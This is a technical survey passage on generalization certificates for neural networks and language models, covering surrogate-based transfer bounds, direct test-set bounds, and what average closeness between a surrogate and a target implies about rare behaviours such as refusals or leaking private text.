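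$$\Pr[f \text{ wrong}] \le 2\rho\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|p_f(z_j)-p_h(z_j)\|_1 + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-p_h(y_i\mid x_i)\right)$$

where the *z*<sub>j</sub> are *M* generated inputs and the (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) are *n* real labeled examples. The target's complexity is still one of the penalties, but that penalty shrinks as *M* grows, so a researcher can reduce it with computing time instead of more real data.

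The difficulty lies in ρ, the largest factor by which an input can be more likely under the true source than under the generator. If the generator almost never produces some kind of real input, the two models could disagree on those inputs without anyone noticing, and a large ρ accounts for this risk. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the density of real inputs is smooth, ρ approaches 4 for a generator that draws half its inputs uniformly at random and makes the rest by adding Gaussian noise to training inputs.

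This limit has little meaning for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. With 50,000 training images and the most favorable smoothness exponent in the lemma, the recipe adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.996, so the generated images are almost pure noise. The error term that should vanish with more data also barely shrinks, because its denominator is the sample size raised to the power 1/3,074, which is only 1.0035 for 50,000 images.

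For text, the generator would have to be another language model. If the true source gave each token 1% more probability than the generator did, ρ would reach about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. Using an independent sample of real, unlabeled inputs instead would make ρ equal to 1. Hsu and colleagues mention this option but do not pursue it.

Their experiments used a small residual network with a test error of 6.7% on CIFAR-10. A standard bound on its generalization gap was about 10<sup>15</sup>. Distillation lowered the bound by a factor of roughly 10<sup>10</sup> with hardly any change to the outputs, but that still left it at around 100,000, for a quantity that can't exceed 1. They also tried a much more complicated proof that uses no generated inputs, but it gave a looser bound. They present that attempt partly as a warning, and say it is unclear how such a method could keep the target's complexity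 from greatly loosening the bound.

A certificate for a small student would have to carry over to the large teacher, but results about distillation often go from teacher to student. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds the student's expected generalization gap using the teacher's gap and the divergence between the two learning processes. This theorem assumes that the teacher's gap is already under control.

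### Choosing a different target

One can also avoid the circularity by restricting the theorem to targets that have some built-in relation to the surrogate.

In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) consider networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data almost perfectly. They give a short proof that such a network generalizes if some small "teacher" network also does well. Roughly, the penalty depends on how rarely a random network fits the sample. If a small teacher fits the sample, every larger network that computes the same function also fits it, and these networks are more common when the teacher is smaller. The penalty therefore depends on the size of the teacher instead of the size of the network drawn.

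Networks that merely memorize also fit the sample, but a random draw is unlikely to pick one when networks equivalent to a small teacher are much more common. The result therefore explains well why fitting the data perfectly need not be harmful. It is limited as a certificate because developers find their networks by gradient descent, which may favor different networks than a random draw would. Bazinet and colleagues describe a computable version in which the teacher comes from pruning, or removing parts of a network. They note that it works only for networks with gated activations and residual connections.

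*A framework for bounding deterministic risk with PAC-Bayes* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) starts from random surrogates and bounds the risk of a fixed predictor. An older argument about majority votes shows how such a link can hold without extra data. Whenever a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the voters are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average voter's error. The link holds at every input because the target is the vote itself, and the surrogates are its voters. According to Bazinet and colleagues, Leblanc and Germain's method splits the loss into conditional parts and also needs no additional data. However, it does not work with random neural networks for problems with more than two classes, and next-token prediction has tens of thousands.

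### The Sparse Semantic Dimension bound

In February 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a bound that gives numerical values for language models. Their surrogate is the language model with a sparse autoencoder inserted at one layer. The autoencoder converts the layer's activations into scores for a dictionary of features, keeps the 64 largest scores, and rebuilds the activations from those features alone. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

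The surrogate may use only a pool *G* of *P* features out of the *m* in the dictionary. With *N* test sequences, the bound is

$$R(f) \le \hat R(h_G) + \hat\epsilon + B\left[\eta + \sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2N}}\,\right], \qquad K = P\ln\frac{em}{P}$$

*R̂*(*h*<sub>G</sub>) is the surrogate's loss on the test sequences. The reconstruction gap ε̂ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the autoencoder. The pool error η*B* accounts for inputs that activate features outside the pool. These inputs occur with probability η, and each could add an error as large as *B*, the largest possible loss. The first square root, multiplied by *B*, is the sparsity penalty, which accounts for choosing the pool. The second accounts for sampling error in the reconstruction gap.

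The experiments used 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a public corpus of web text, and chose the pool on 6,250 other sequences. In bits per token, the terms are:

| Term | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's test loss | 7.37 | 6.43 |
| Reconstruction gap | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Pool error | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sparsity penalty | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Sampling error of the gap | 0.09 | 0.11 |
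| Bound | 14.84 | 13.60 |
| Uniform random guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

The smoothing weight α is 0.5, so half of each certified prediction comes from the uniform distribution.

The sparsity penalty makes up almost half of each bound but has little to do with sparsity. For GPT-2 Small, the pool contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, so there are far fewer possible pools than the approximation *P* ln(*em*/*P*) gives. Counting them exactly lowers the penalty from 6.96 to 1.44 bits and the bound from 14.84 to about 9.3. Gemma-2B's bound also falls to about 9.3. If the pool contained the whole dictionary, both the pool error and the penalty for choosing a pool would disappear.

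Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest that a lower sparse semantic dimension, their name for *P* ln(*em*/*P*), certifies better generalization. But on sequences of random tokens, GPT-2 Small's sparsity penalty was 6.95 bits, practically the same as for English. The total bound rose to 25.23 bits mainly because the model predicts random tokens badly. The reconstruction gap is more informative about the dictionary. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal shuffled the features before rebuilding the activations, the gap grew by about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 Small and 8.5 for Gemma-2B, so the particular features matter.

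The circularity could also return through the reconstruction gap, which is a measured difference between target and surrogate. Measuring it on the 70,000 sequences is legitimate if nobody used those sequences to train the language model or the autoencoder. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal assume this by treating both as "frozen oracles" chosen before the evaluation sample. They don't report checking it, and they describe C4 as representing the distribution on which the language models were trained, so some of the same web pages could be in the training data. The effect on these averages is probably small, but the theorem doesn't account for it. They did choose the pool on separate text, so the bound didn't need to include a penalty for that choice. They acknowledge that they use the measured η without adding its sampling error, which would add roughly 0.1 bits.

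If the independence assumption holds, the surrogate isn't needed to certify the original model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model's test loss gives a tighter bound, and defend their own bound as an explanation of why the model generalizes. With the same 70,000 sequences and smoothing, the direct bound for GPT-2 Small would be below 8 bits per token.

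## Linking the two models with fresh data

Training data cannot link the surrogate to the target, because the target may have fitted those data in ways that don't generalize. Inputs that neither model has trained on avoid this problem. The two finished models are then fixed functions, so running both on a random sample of such inputs gives an estimate of how often they differ. Bazinet and colleagues built their transfer bounds this way. Figures below without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

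### Counting disagreements

Their simplest theorem concerns the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. Take *m* fresh inputs, without labels, and count the number *k* on which the target *f* and the surrogate *h* give different answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k, m, \delta)$$

The last term is an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate. It is the highest rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer disagreements in *m* inputs is at least δ.

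If the target is wrong on an input and the surrogate is right, their answers differ, so the target's error rate exceeds the surrogate's by at most the share of all inputs on which they disagree. That share is unknown, but the number of disagreements in a sample of independent fresh inputs follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper confidence limit on the share.

Suppose the two models disagree on 200 of 10,000 fresh inputs. At 99% confidence, the disagreement rate is at most about 2.35%. If the surrogate has a certified error of 20%, the target's error is at most about 22.35%. The surrogate's certificate and the disagreement limit each fail with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

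This bound has no term for the target's complexity, so the target can have any architecture and any number of parameters, and it can have trained on the same sample as the surrogate. The only new requirement is a set of inputs from the same source that neither model has used. If the surrogate has trained on these inputs, the disagreement limit must hold for every surrogate that training could have produced, so the bound includes the penalty for the surrogate's code length twice.

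Kääriäinen (2005), in *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data*, estimated disagreement on unlabeled inputs to turn bounds for randomized classifiers into bounds for deterministic ones. He applied the method to cross-validation, which trains several classifiers on different parts of the data and tests each on the part left out of its training. The unlabeled inputs then link these classifiers to a final one trained on all the labeled data. Kääriäinen and Langford, in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, list the method among the ways to get tight bounds without giving up training data. So a way to extend a randomized classifier's certificate to a deterministic one existed well before the work on deep networks that certified only the randomized one.

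### Probabilities and log loss

Counting different answers ignores how confident the models are. For losses that depend on the output probabilities, Bazinet and colleagues measure the average distance between the two models' probabilities,

$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|p_f(x_i) - p_h(x_i)\|_1$$

which adds up the absolute differences over all possible answers and lies between 0 and 2. The theorem applies to Lipschitz losses, meaning those that change by at most *K* times this distance. It states that

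$$R(f) \le R(h) + 2K\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\frac{d}{2}, \frac{\ln 1/\delta}{m}\right)$$

The function kl<sup>−1</sup> plays the same role as the binomial limit, but for averages of quantities between 0 and 1. It gives the largest true average *p* for which the divergence between a coin with bias *d*/2 and a coin with bias *p* is at most the function's second argument. The theorem also allows a random surrogate, with *R(h)* and *d* averaged over its possible weights, so the theorem works with PAC-Bayes bounds.

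This version still needs no labels, but it is useless for log loss, because log loss changes very fast when a probability is near zero. If one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.0001, the probabilities differ by less than a thousandth, but the losses differ by 2.3 nats. Smoothing keeps *K* finite, but *K* is then *V*/α, the number of possible answers divided by the smoothing weight. With ten classes and α = 0.001, *K* is 10,000. A set of 10,800 inputs would then add 8.5 nats to the bound even if the two models were identical, and the loss itself is capped at 9.21 nats. With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.01, *K* is about 5 million, and bringing the added term below 1 nat would take over 46 million independent inputs, even for identical models.

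The correct answer is what settles whether such a small difference in probability matters. For log loss, Bazinet and colleagues therefore use labeled held-out data and compute *d*<sub>L</sub>, the average absolute difference between the two models' losses on the same example. The bound is then

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \lambda\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\frac{d_L}{\lambda}, \frac{\ln 1/\delta}{m}\right)$$

where λ is the range of the loss. The constant *K* is gone, but so is the advantage of not needing labels. They describe this as the weaker result.

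### Certificates for image classifiers

Bazinet and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. The target models were a small convolutional network for the digits and an 18-layer residual network for the photographs. They set aside 10% of the training images for validation and used 20% of the rest (10,800 digits and 9,000 photographs) to measure disagreement. They repeated everything five times and report averages, at 99% confidence.

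Each surrogate based on model compression started as a network trained on part of the data, 20% for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10. A SubLoRA adapter was then added and trained on the remaining images, and the certificate was computed on those same images. On MNIST, the surrogate's certified error of 2.45% gave a certified error of 3.45% for the target, whose test error was 0.50%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's certified error of 20.15% gave 35.06% for the target, whose test error was 5.84%.

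They also certified surrogates in other ways. The table shows the resulting certificates for the same two targets:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Best non-random subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| No surrogate (partition-based bound) | 86.55% | 90.58% |
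| Target's test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The partition-based bound, which divides the input space into regions, is one of the few earlier bounds computable for an unmodified network. Random guessing errs 90% of the time on both tasks, so that bound is nearly or entirely vacuous here. A bound based on the size of the weights put the error at no more than a figure above 100 million percent. The transfer bounds are much tighter than both.

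Most of the improvement comes from held-out testing, though. The best surrogate in the table was trained on a random subset of the images, and its certificate is simply its score on the rest. Pick-To-Learn and the non-random methods also train on a subset, but they choose it by looking at the data, so their bounds include a penalty for that choice.

Certifying the compression surrogates is also close to testing them on held-out data. Their adapters take up 30 to 40 bytes, in networks already trained on thousands of images. Bazinet and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the bound favored adapters so small that the network improved only marginally after pretraining, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 moved just 1.6 nats from its starting distribution. In both cases, the surrogate learned nearly everything from the pretraining images, and the images used to compute the certificate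 serve mainly as a test set.

### A better target can get a looser certificate

On CIFAR-10, the target makes fewer than half as many errors as the surrogate, yet its certificate is 15 points worse. This follows from counting disagreements without asking which model is right. The disagreement rate is the sum

$$\Pr[f \text{ right}, h \text{ wrong}] + \Pr[f \text{ wrong}, h \text{ right}] + \Pr[\text{both wrong, differently}]$$

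Only the middle term makes the target worse than the surrogate. Inputs that the target gets right and the surrogate gets wrong make the target better than the surrogate, but the bound adds them to the target's error.

The surrogate's test error was 14.95%, which is 9.1 points above the target's, so the target was right and the surrogate wrong on at least 9.1% of images. The increase in the certificate implies that the two models disagreed on about 14% of images. The target was therefore right in at least roughly two thirds of the disagreements.

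Since the disagreement rate is at least *R(h)* − *R(f)*, the certificate for the target can't be lower than

$$2R(h) - R(f)$$

With this surrogate, the target's certificate could not fall below 24.1%, however many images one used. If further training made the target perfect without changing the surrogate, this minimum would rise to 29.9%. The certificate is also never lower than the surrogate's error, so this method cannot show that the target is better than the surrogate.

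The same effect rules out the separately trained surrogates for language models. The SubLoRA version of GPT-2 has a validation loss about 6 bits per token above the ordinary model's, so the average absolute difference between their losses must be at least that large. Adding this difference to the surrogate's certificate of 12.12 bits gives about 18 bits, which is worse than uniform guessing. The surrogate's certificate for top-1 error is 96.41%, so the target's would be vacuous if the two models chose different tokens more than 3.6% of the time, which they surely do.

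A useful surrogate has to be nearly as good as the target and make nearly the same choices. Quantized copies come closest. Bazinet and colleagues compared language models fine-tuned as classifiers with copies rounded to 2, 4 or 8 bits. Rounding everything to 2 bits damaged the models considerably, but the 4-bit copies disagreed with the originals on only about 2% of inputs. Even the rounded copies, however, were too large for a non-vacuous compression bound on this task. The low disagreement therefore limits the difference between the two error rates to about 2 points, but it doesn't limit either rate. This is still useful to someone who wants to replace a model with a smaller copy and has other evidence that the original works.

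### Language models as classifiers

These experiments, and another in which the surrogate learned to imitate the target, used GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller network for processing text. Each model read a whole Amazon product review and classified it as positive or negative. The certificates apply to fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, not to GPT-2 as a next-token predictor. Bazinet and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

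In the imitation experiment, about 500,000 reviews had labels and about 2.8 million did not. The target labeled the rest, and the surrogate learned from both sets. The surrogate was a frozen pretrained network with a small trained adapter. The experiment used the Huber loss to score the models, which grows with the square of small errors in the output probabilities and in proportion to large ones. For this loss, *K* is small enough for the Lipschitz theorem to work.

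| Model | Surrogate's test loss | Surrogate's certificate | Target's certificate | Target's test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.010 |

The surrogate was trained on the same reviews used to measure disagreement, so the bound penalizes its code length twice. The bound therefore favored adapters of about 2 kilobytes, even though larger ones might have imitated the target better. Bazinet and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 did worse because it is twice as large as DistilBERT, while the best adapter was the same size for both.

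Bazinet and colleagues call both certificates non-vacuous because they are below the Huber loss's maximum of 0.18, but a classifier that always gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.08. By that standard, only DistilBERT's certificate is non-vacuous. Both certificates are probably looser than they need to be, since *K* was set to 0.2. The loss averages over the two classes, so 0.1 seems to be enough. That would lower the certificates to about 0.043 for DistilBERT and 0.102 for GPT-2, which is still worse than uniform guessing. Bazinet and colleagues also computed certificates for the share of wrong answers, and both models' certificates were below the 50% expected from random guessing.

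If the method were extended to next-token prediction, *m* would have to count documents rather than tokens, because neighboring tokens are not independent, and the disagreement would have to be averaged over each document. The surrogate's certificate would also have to cover new documents. The best published bounds for quantized models are token-level and cover only contexts from the sample. Adding a disagreement rate from new documents to one of these bounds would combine error rates for two different populations, and the sum would not be a valid bound for either.

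### Testing the target directly

Anyone with fresh labeled data can skip the surrogate and test the target. With *m* independent test examples *T*, and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$R(f) \le \hat R_T(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 1/\delta}{2m}}$$

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves a version that limits errors in both directions and so has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The formula resembles the compression bound without the code-length term. That term accounts for choosing the model after seeing the data, and it is unnecessary here because the test examples did not influence the choice. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the one-sided margin is 1.5 percentage points for a network of any size.

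The binomial limit is tighter still when errors are rare. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on images from a labeled training set. If the targets had the same error rate on those images as on the test set, a direct test would certify error rates of at most 0.7% for MNIST and 6.5% for CIFAR-10. The best surrogate gave bounds of 1.79% and 17.36%. For smoothed log loss, where their theorem requires the labels anyway, the direct test would give about 0.03 nats on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10. The compression surrogates gave 0.18 and 1.79, and the random subsets gave 0.07 and 0.69.

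One could improve the labeled version of the transfer bound by keeping the sign of the loss difference, so that inputs on which the target does better would lower the bound. Apart from sampling error, the result would be

$$R(f) + [\text{certificate for } h - R(h)]$$

Adding the difference between the two models' risks to the surrogate's certified bound gives the target's true risk plus any slack in the surrogate's certificate. Testing the target directly estimates the same true risk without the slack. Going through the surrogate can do better only if its certificate is extremely tight and the two models are so similar that the difference between their losses is easier to estimate than the target's loss, and even then the advantage disappears with more test data.

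More test data for next-token prediction is easy to get, because each token in a document is the label for the text before it. Fresh documents collected to measure disagreement between the two models can therefore be used to test the deployed model directly. With 10,000 documents and α = 0.01, the margin for GPT-2 is 0.34 bits. If its average loss on them matched its validation loss of 4.35 bits, the certified loss of the unmodified GPT-2 would be about 4.7 bits per token. With 1,000 documents, it would be about 5.4 bits. The best surrogate bound for new documents is 12.12 bits, and the best token-level bounds, which cover less, are above 7.6. The direct test still requires smoothing for the log loss, but the weights don't need to change.

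The direct test requires documents drawn independently from the source of interest, and none of them can have been in the training data, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the web. If someone uses the test set to choose among models, the margin must account for that choice. Picking the best of 1,000 checkpoints would raise it from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The transfer bound's disagreement set must be independent in the same way, so its data requirements are no easier to meet. A compression bound on its own is easier to apply in this respect, because its sample can overlap with the training data.

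### When labels are expensive

Bazinet and colleagues defend using a surrogate by pointing out that unlabeled data are much cheaper and faster to get. This is irrelevant to next-token prediction but could matter a great deal for other tasks. For instance, deciding whether a medical answer is correct may take a specialist's time, whereas checking whether two models give the same answer takes only computation. The surrogate still needs labels for its own certificate, but it can reuse labels from the target's training.

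Setting labels aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which matters when labels are scarce. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, say that practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 percent of their data for testing. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) examined whether a bound that uses all the data for training could do better when there are few examples. On artificial classification problems with one input variable, PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with a simple test-set bound but did worse than the binomial test-set bound. This suggests that even a small test set is hard to beat, although the problems are very simple and the bounds are not transfer bounds.

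Matching the transfer bounds also takes surprisingly few labels. On MNIST, a direct test on 200 labeled digits with one mistake would certify an error of at most 3.3%, slightly better than the 3.45% from the compression surrogate. On CIFAR-10, 20 labeled photographs with one mistake would certify an error of at most 29%, compared with 35.06%. The targets would be expected to make about one mistake in each test. In these cases, using the surrogate would be worthwhile only if labels were almost unobtainable.

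A hospital might have trained a classifier on every diagnosis it has and face a wait of years for new patients' outcomes. It could train a second classifier on half the old cases, test it on the other half, and measure how often the two classifiers disagree on the new patients. The transfer bound would then provide a guarantee for the first classifier before it can be tested directly, as long as the new patients come from the same population as the old ones.

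Where a few labels are available, one can stretch them without a surrogate for the target. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a language model as a judge of many outputs and treats its verdicts as noisy labels. A small set with human labels shows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and a statistical test then takes those rates into account. Suppose the judge flags a share *t* of the bad outputs and a share *s* of the good ones. If the target's failure rate is *R*, the judge flags a share *q* = *tR* + *s*(1 − *R*) of all outputs, so

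$$R = \frac{q-s}{t-s}$$

If a judge catches 90% of failures (*t*), wrongly flags 5% of good outputs (*s*) and flags 9% of all outputs, the implied failure rate is about 4.7%. The real test must also allow for uncertainty in *t* and *s*, which *Noisy but Valid* does while controlling type I error, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. When *t* and *s* are close, the judge is nearly useless, and small errors in either rate greatly change the estimate. But a weak judge only makes the result less certain. The result still describes the same model, and a better target model does not automatically get a worse result.

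### Explaining generalization

Another defense of the surrogate is that a test score measures how well a model does on new data but doesn't explain why. Compression bounds are mostly meant to explain why, by showing that a model with a short description fits a large sample, so being looser than the test score is not an objection to them.

It's less clear that a transfer bound explains anything about the target. If the target agrees with a simple surrogate on 98% of fresh inputs, it computes nearly the same function as something simple, which is informative. But this agreement is measured on held-out data, and nothing in the argument implies that a network trained in the ordinary way will agree with a simpler one on unseen inputs. The surrogate in the CIFAR-10 experiment isn't simple in the relevant sense either, because its 30-byte code describes only the last adjustment to a network that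 had already learned from half of the training data.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues make a similar criticism of PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior comes from part of the data. These bounds are usually close to those obtained by training on that part alone and testing on the rest, so the method looks like "an unduly complex way to get test bounds", and tighter test bounds exist. The criticism fits the CIFAR-10 surrogate that moved 1.6 nats from its prior well.

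They also prove, more generally, that for most PAC-Bayes bounds the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. One of their examples compares two priors. The first gives equal weight to two classifiers, one perfect on 500 examples and the other wrong on half of them, and yields a certified average error of 6.2%. The second is concentrated on a single classifier that errs 10% of the time and yields 15.5%, even though its average error is lower than the first prior's 25%. A good guarantee depends on having enough prior weight on classifiers that do very well, and the bound doesn't explain why such classifiers exist or why training finds them.

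This seems right, but it is less damaging for compression bounds with a code fixed before anyone sees the data. With such a code, a model's prior weight reflects the length of its description, so we learn something about the data and the architecture when we find a good model with a high weight. We still don't know why text has predictors with short descriptions. The explanation for the target is also incomplete until someone shows why ordinary training ends up close to one of these predictors.

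## What closeness on average leaves open about particular behaviors

A transfer bound limits the target's average loss or error rate. People usually want to know something narrower about a chatbot, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or repeats a private address from its training text. A behavior of this kind is an event in the model's output on some class of prompts. To specify one, a researcher has to choose a class of prompts, with a probability for each prompt, and a set *E* of outputs that count. The rate of the behavior in a model *f* is then

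$$b(f) = \Pr_{x \sim \text{class}}\left[\text{the output of } f \text{ on } x \text{ is in } E\right]$$

The error rate is one such behavior, where the class is all inputs and the event is a wrong answer. A certificate for the error rate covers only that behavior. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

### Equal loss, agreement and small divergence

Two models can be close in at least three ways:

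- They have the same average loss.
- They give the same answer on most inputs.
- Their output distributions have a small divergence, on average over contexts.

Equal average loss does not guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the target or that the divergence between them is small. Suppose that on a 100-question exam, the target gets questions 1 to 10 wrong and the surrogate gets questions 11 to 20 wrong. Both have an error rate of 10%, but they disagree on 20 questions. If questions 1 to 10 are the medical ones, the surrogate answers every medical question correctly even though the target gets them all wrong.

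Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. This limit is useful for classifiers that rarely make mistakes but nearly useless for next-token prediction, where two models that each get 40% of tokens wrong could disagree on 80% of them.

Log loss has the same problem. A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits per token, and so does a model that gives half of the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8. Two models must be close to each other if both losses are close to the lowest that any model could achieve, because both models are then close to the true source. But nobody knows the lowest possible loss for text, and the losses would have to be very close to it. If both were within 0.1 nats of it, the models' probabilities for some event at the next token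 could still differ by up to 45 percentage points.

Agreement on the first choice and small divergence don't imply each other. If the target gives "yes" a probability of 51% and the surrogate gives it 99%, they have the same first choice, but sampling from the target produces something else 49% of the time, compared with 1% for the surrogate. Conversely, nearly identical distributions can have different first choices. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.05% and 49.95%, moving a tenth of a percentage point from the first to the second reverses their order.

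Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves a limit on such reversals using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The most probable token can change only if this distance is at least half the gap in probability between the target's top two tokens. A small distance therefore guarantees the same first choice where the target is confident, but not where its top two tokens are nearly tied, which may well be the case when a chatbot's reply could start with a refusal.

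### Rare prompts and rare behaviors

Suppose an auditor has shown that the target and the surrogate disagree on at most 2% of prompts. For any behavior defined on the same population of prompts, the two models' rates then differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the surrogate never shows the behavior, the auditor can certify only that the target shows it on at most 2% of prompts, which is up to 20,000 a day for a service that receives a million. More evidence about the surrogate cannot lower this limit.

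The limit is weaker for a narrower class of prompts. If the class makes up a share π of all prompts and the overall disagreement rate is *d*, the models can disagree on up to *d*/π of the class, or on all of it if *d* exceeds π. Perhaps 1 prompt in 10,000 is a request for help with a serious crime. The models could behave differently on every one of these prompts, and this would account for only 0.5% of the disagreement the certificate allows.

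Finding no disagreement at all helps less than one might expect. After *m* independent inputs without a disagreement, the upper limit at 99% confidence is

$$1 - 0.01^{1/m} \approx \frac{4.6}{m}$$

A limit of one in a million requires about 4.6 million inputs. An auditor who tests the target directly on that many inputs and never sees the behavior gets the same limit without a surrogate.

The surrogate's own rate also needs a certificate, which takes far more examples. If a surrogate with a code of *C* bits never shows the behavior in *n* independent examples, a sharper form of the compression bound limits its rate to about (*C* ln 2 + ln 1/δ)/*n*. For a code of one million bits and ten million documents, this limit is 6.9%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 693 billion documents. Even an 80-bit code, the smallest that Lamb and colleagues used for their safety classifiers,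 would need about 60 million examples to reach that limit.

An auditor can get a tighter limit on disagreement within a class of prompts by sampling from that class instead of from all prompts. If the auditor samples 460 dangerous requests and finds no disagreement, the limit on the disagreement rate within that class is 1%. This is probably the most useful thing an auditor can do, but it requires a population of dangerous requests to sample from. People who try to get around a model's refusals adapt their prompts to the model, so later requests may not resemble the sample.

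The disagreement theorem needs no labels, but it applies to short answers that a program can compare. Two models' replies to the same prompt are rarely identical, even if the models are extremely similar. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models with copies rounded to 8 bits. The copies assigned practically the same likelihood to reference text as the originals, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched token for token. To count disagreements about a behavior, a person or program has to judge whether each reply shows it. A judge that can do this can also test the target directly. Its mistakes also limit how low a rate it can establish. A judge that wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000 can't by itself establish a rate of one in a million.

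### Disagreement over a whole reply

Researchers usually measure agreement between language models one token at a time. Suppose two models start from the same prompt and always output their most probable token, and their first choices differ at 2% of positions. The chance that their texts differ within the first *L* tokens is at most 2% times *L*. This limit, called a union bound, reaches 100% at 50 tokens, so it guarantees nothing at that length or beyond. If disagreements occurred independently, the chance after 50 tokens would be 64%.

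If a compressed copy had a 2% chance of diverging from the original at each token, 7.5% of texts would still be identical after 128 tokens. Real models appear to diverge at a similar pace. In Kaya's experiment, where replies had at most 128 new tokens, the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B matched the original in 8% of replies.

Over 90% of the same copy's replies differed from the original's, but the judgment of whether the reply was harmful changed for only 9.6% of prompts. The union bound therefore greatly overestimates how often behavior changes, but it is hard to tighten as a guarantee without knowing which tokens matter, because a single early token can turn a refusal into compliance. After the first difference, the two models also continue from different contexts, so a disagreement rate measured on shared contexts no longer applies. Felicio, who measured changed tokens only on shared contexts,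 acknowledges that these statistics do not show how the changes compound in free generation.

Keeping the union bound below 1% for a 500-token reply would require a disagreement rate below 1 in 50,000 tokens. Confirming such a rate at 99% confidence would take about 230,000 independent contexts with no disagreements.

### From divergence to behavior

A divergence between output distributions provides a limit for sampled text. Let *P* be the target's distribution over replies and *Q* the surrogate's. Pinsker's inequality states that for any event *E*,

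$$|P(E) - Q(E)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the contexts that the target itself would produce. If the average is κ per token and the reply has *L* tokens, the limit becomes

$$|P(E) - Q(E)| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\kappa}{2}}$$

This applies to every behavior at once, including those that nobody has thought of. It also grows with the square root of the length, whereas the union bound grows in proportion to it. The table shows the largest possible difference in the rate of a behavior for three values of κ:

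| Divergence per token | 1 token | 10 tokens | Length at which the limit reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 2.2% | 7.1% | 2,000 tokens |
| 0.035 nats (0.05 bits) | 13.2% | 41.6% | 58 tokens |
| 0.108 nats | 23.2% | 73.5% | 19 tokens |

The middle row is the average divergence between student and teacher in *Requential Coding*. That student is perhaps the certified language model with the strongest evidence of closeness to its target, yet the limit guarantees nothing about a reply of three or four sentences. The last row is the median divergence Felicio found for models with simple 4-bit rounding, and the first row is near the low end of the range in that study.

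Pinsker's inequality is wasteful when the surrogate rarely shows the behavior. If the rate is *q* in the surrogate and *p* in the target, a sharper inequality is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

Suppose the target's divergence from the surrogate averages 0.05 bits per token, or 1 bit over a 20-token reply, and the surrogate shows a behavior once in a million replies. Pinsker's inequality allows the target to show it in up to 59% of replies. The sharper inequality lowers that limit to 6.8%, which is still 68,000 times the surrogate's rate. If the 1 bit were instead the divergence of the surrogate from the target, averaged over the surrogate's replies, the target's rate could be as high as 50%.

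All of this depends on averaging over the right contexts. The divergence in *Requential Coding* comes from text like the training data, so it can't be assumed to hold for conversations about crimes. Using a mixed set of prompts doesn't solve this, because a rare class barely affects the average. If a class makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts and all replies are equally long, an average of 0.05 bits per token allows a divergence as high as 500 bits per token within that class.

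Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies, most of them quantized or pruned, and found that divergence was unevenly spread. On solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for most of the divergence. Total variation distance predicted how many first choices changed much better than divergence did. The ratio between total variation distance and the share of first choices that changed had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

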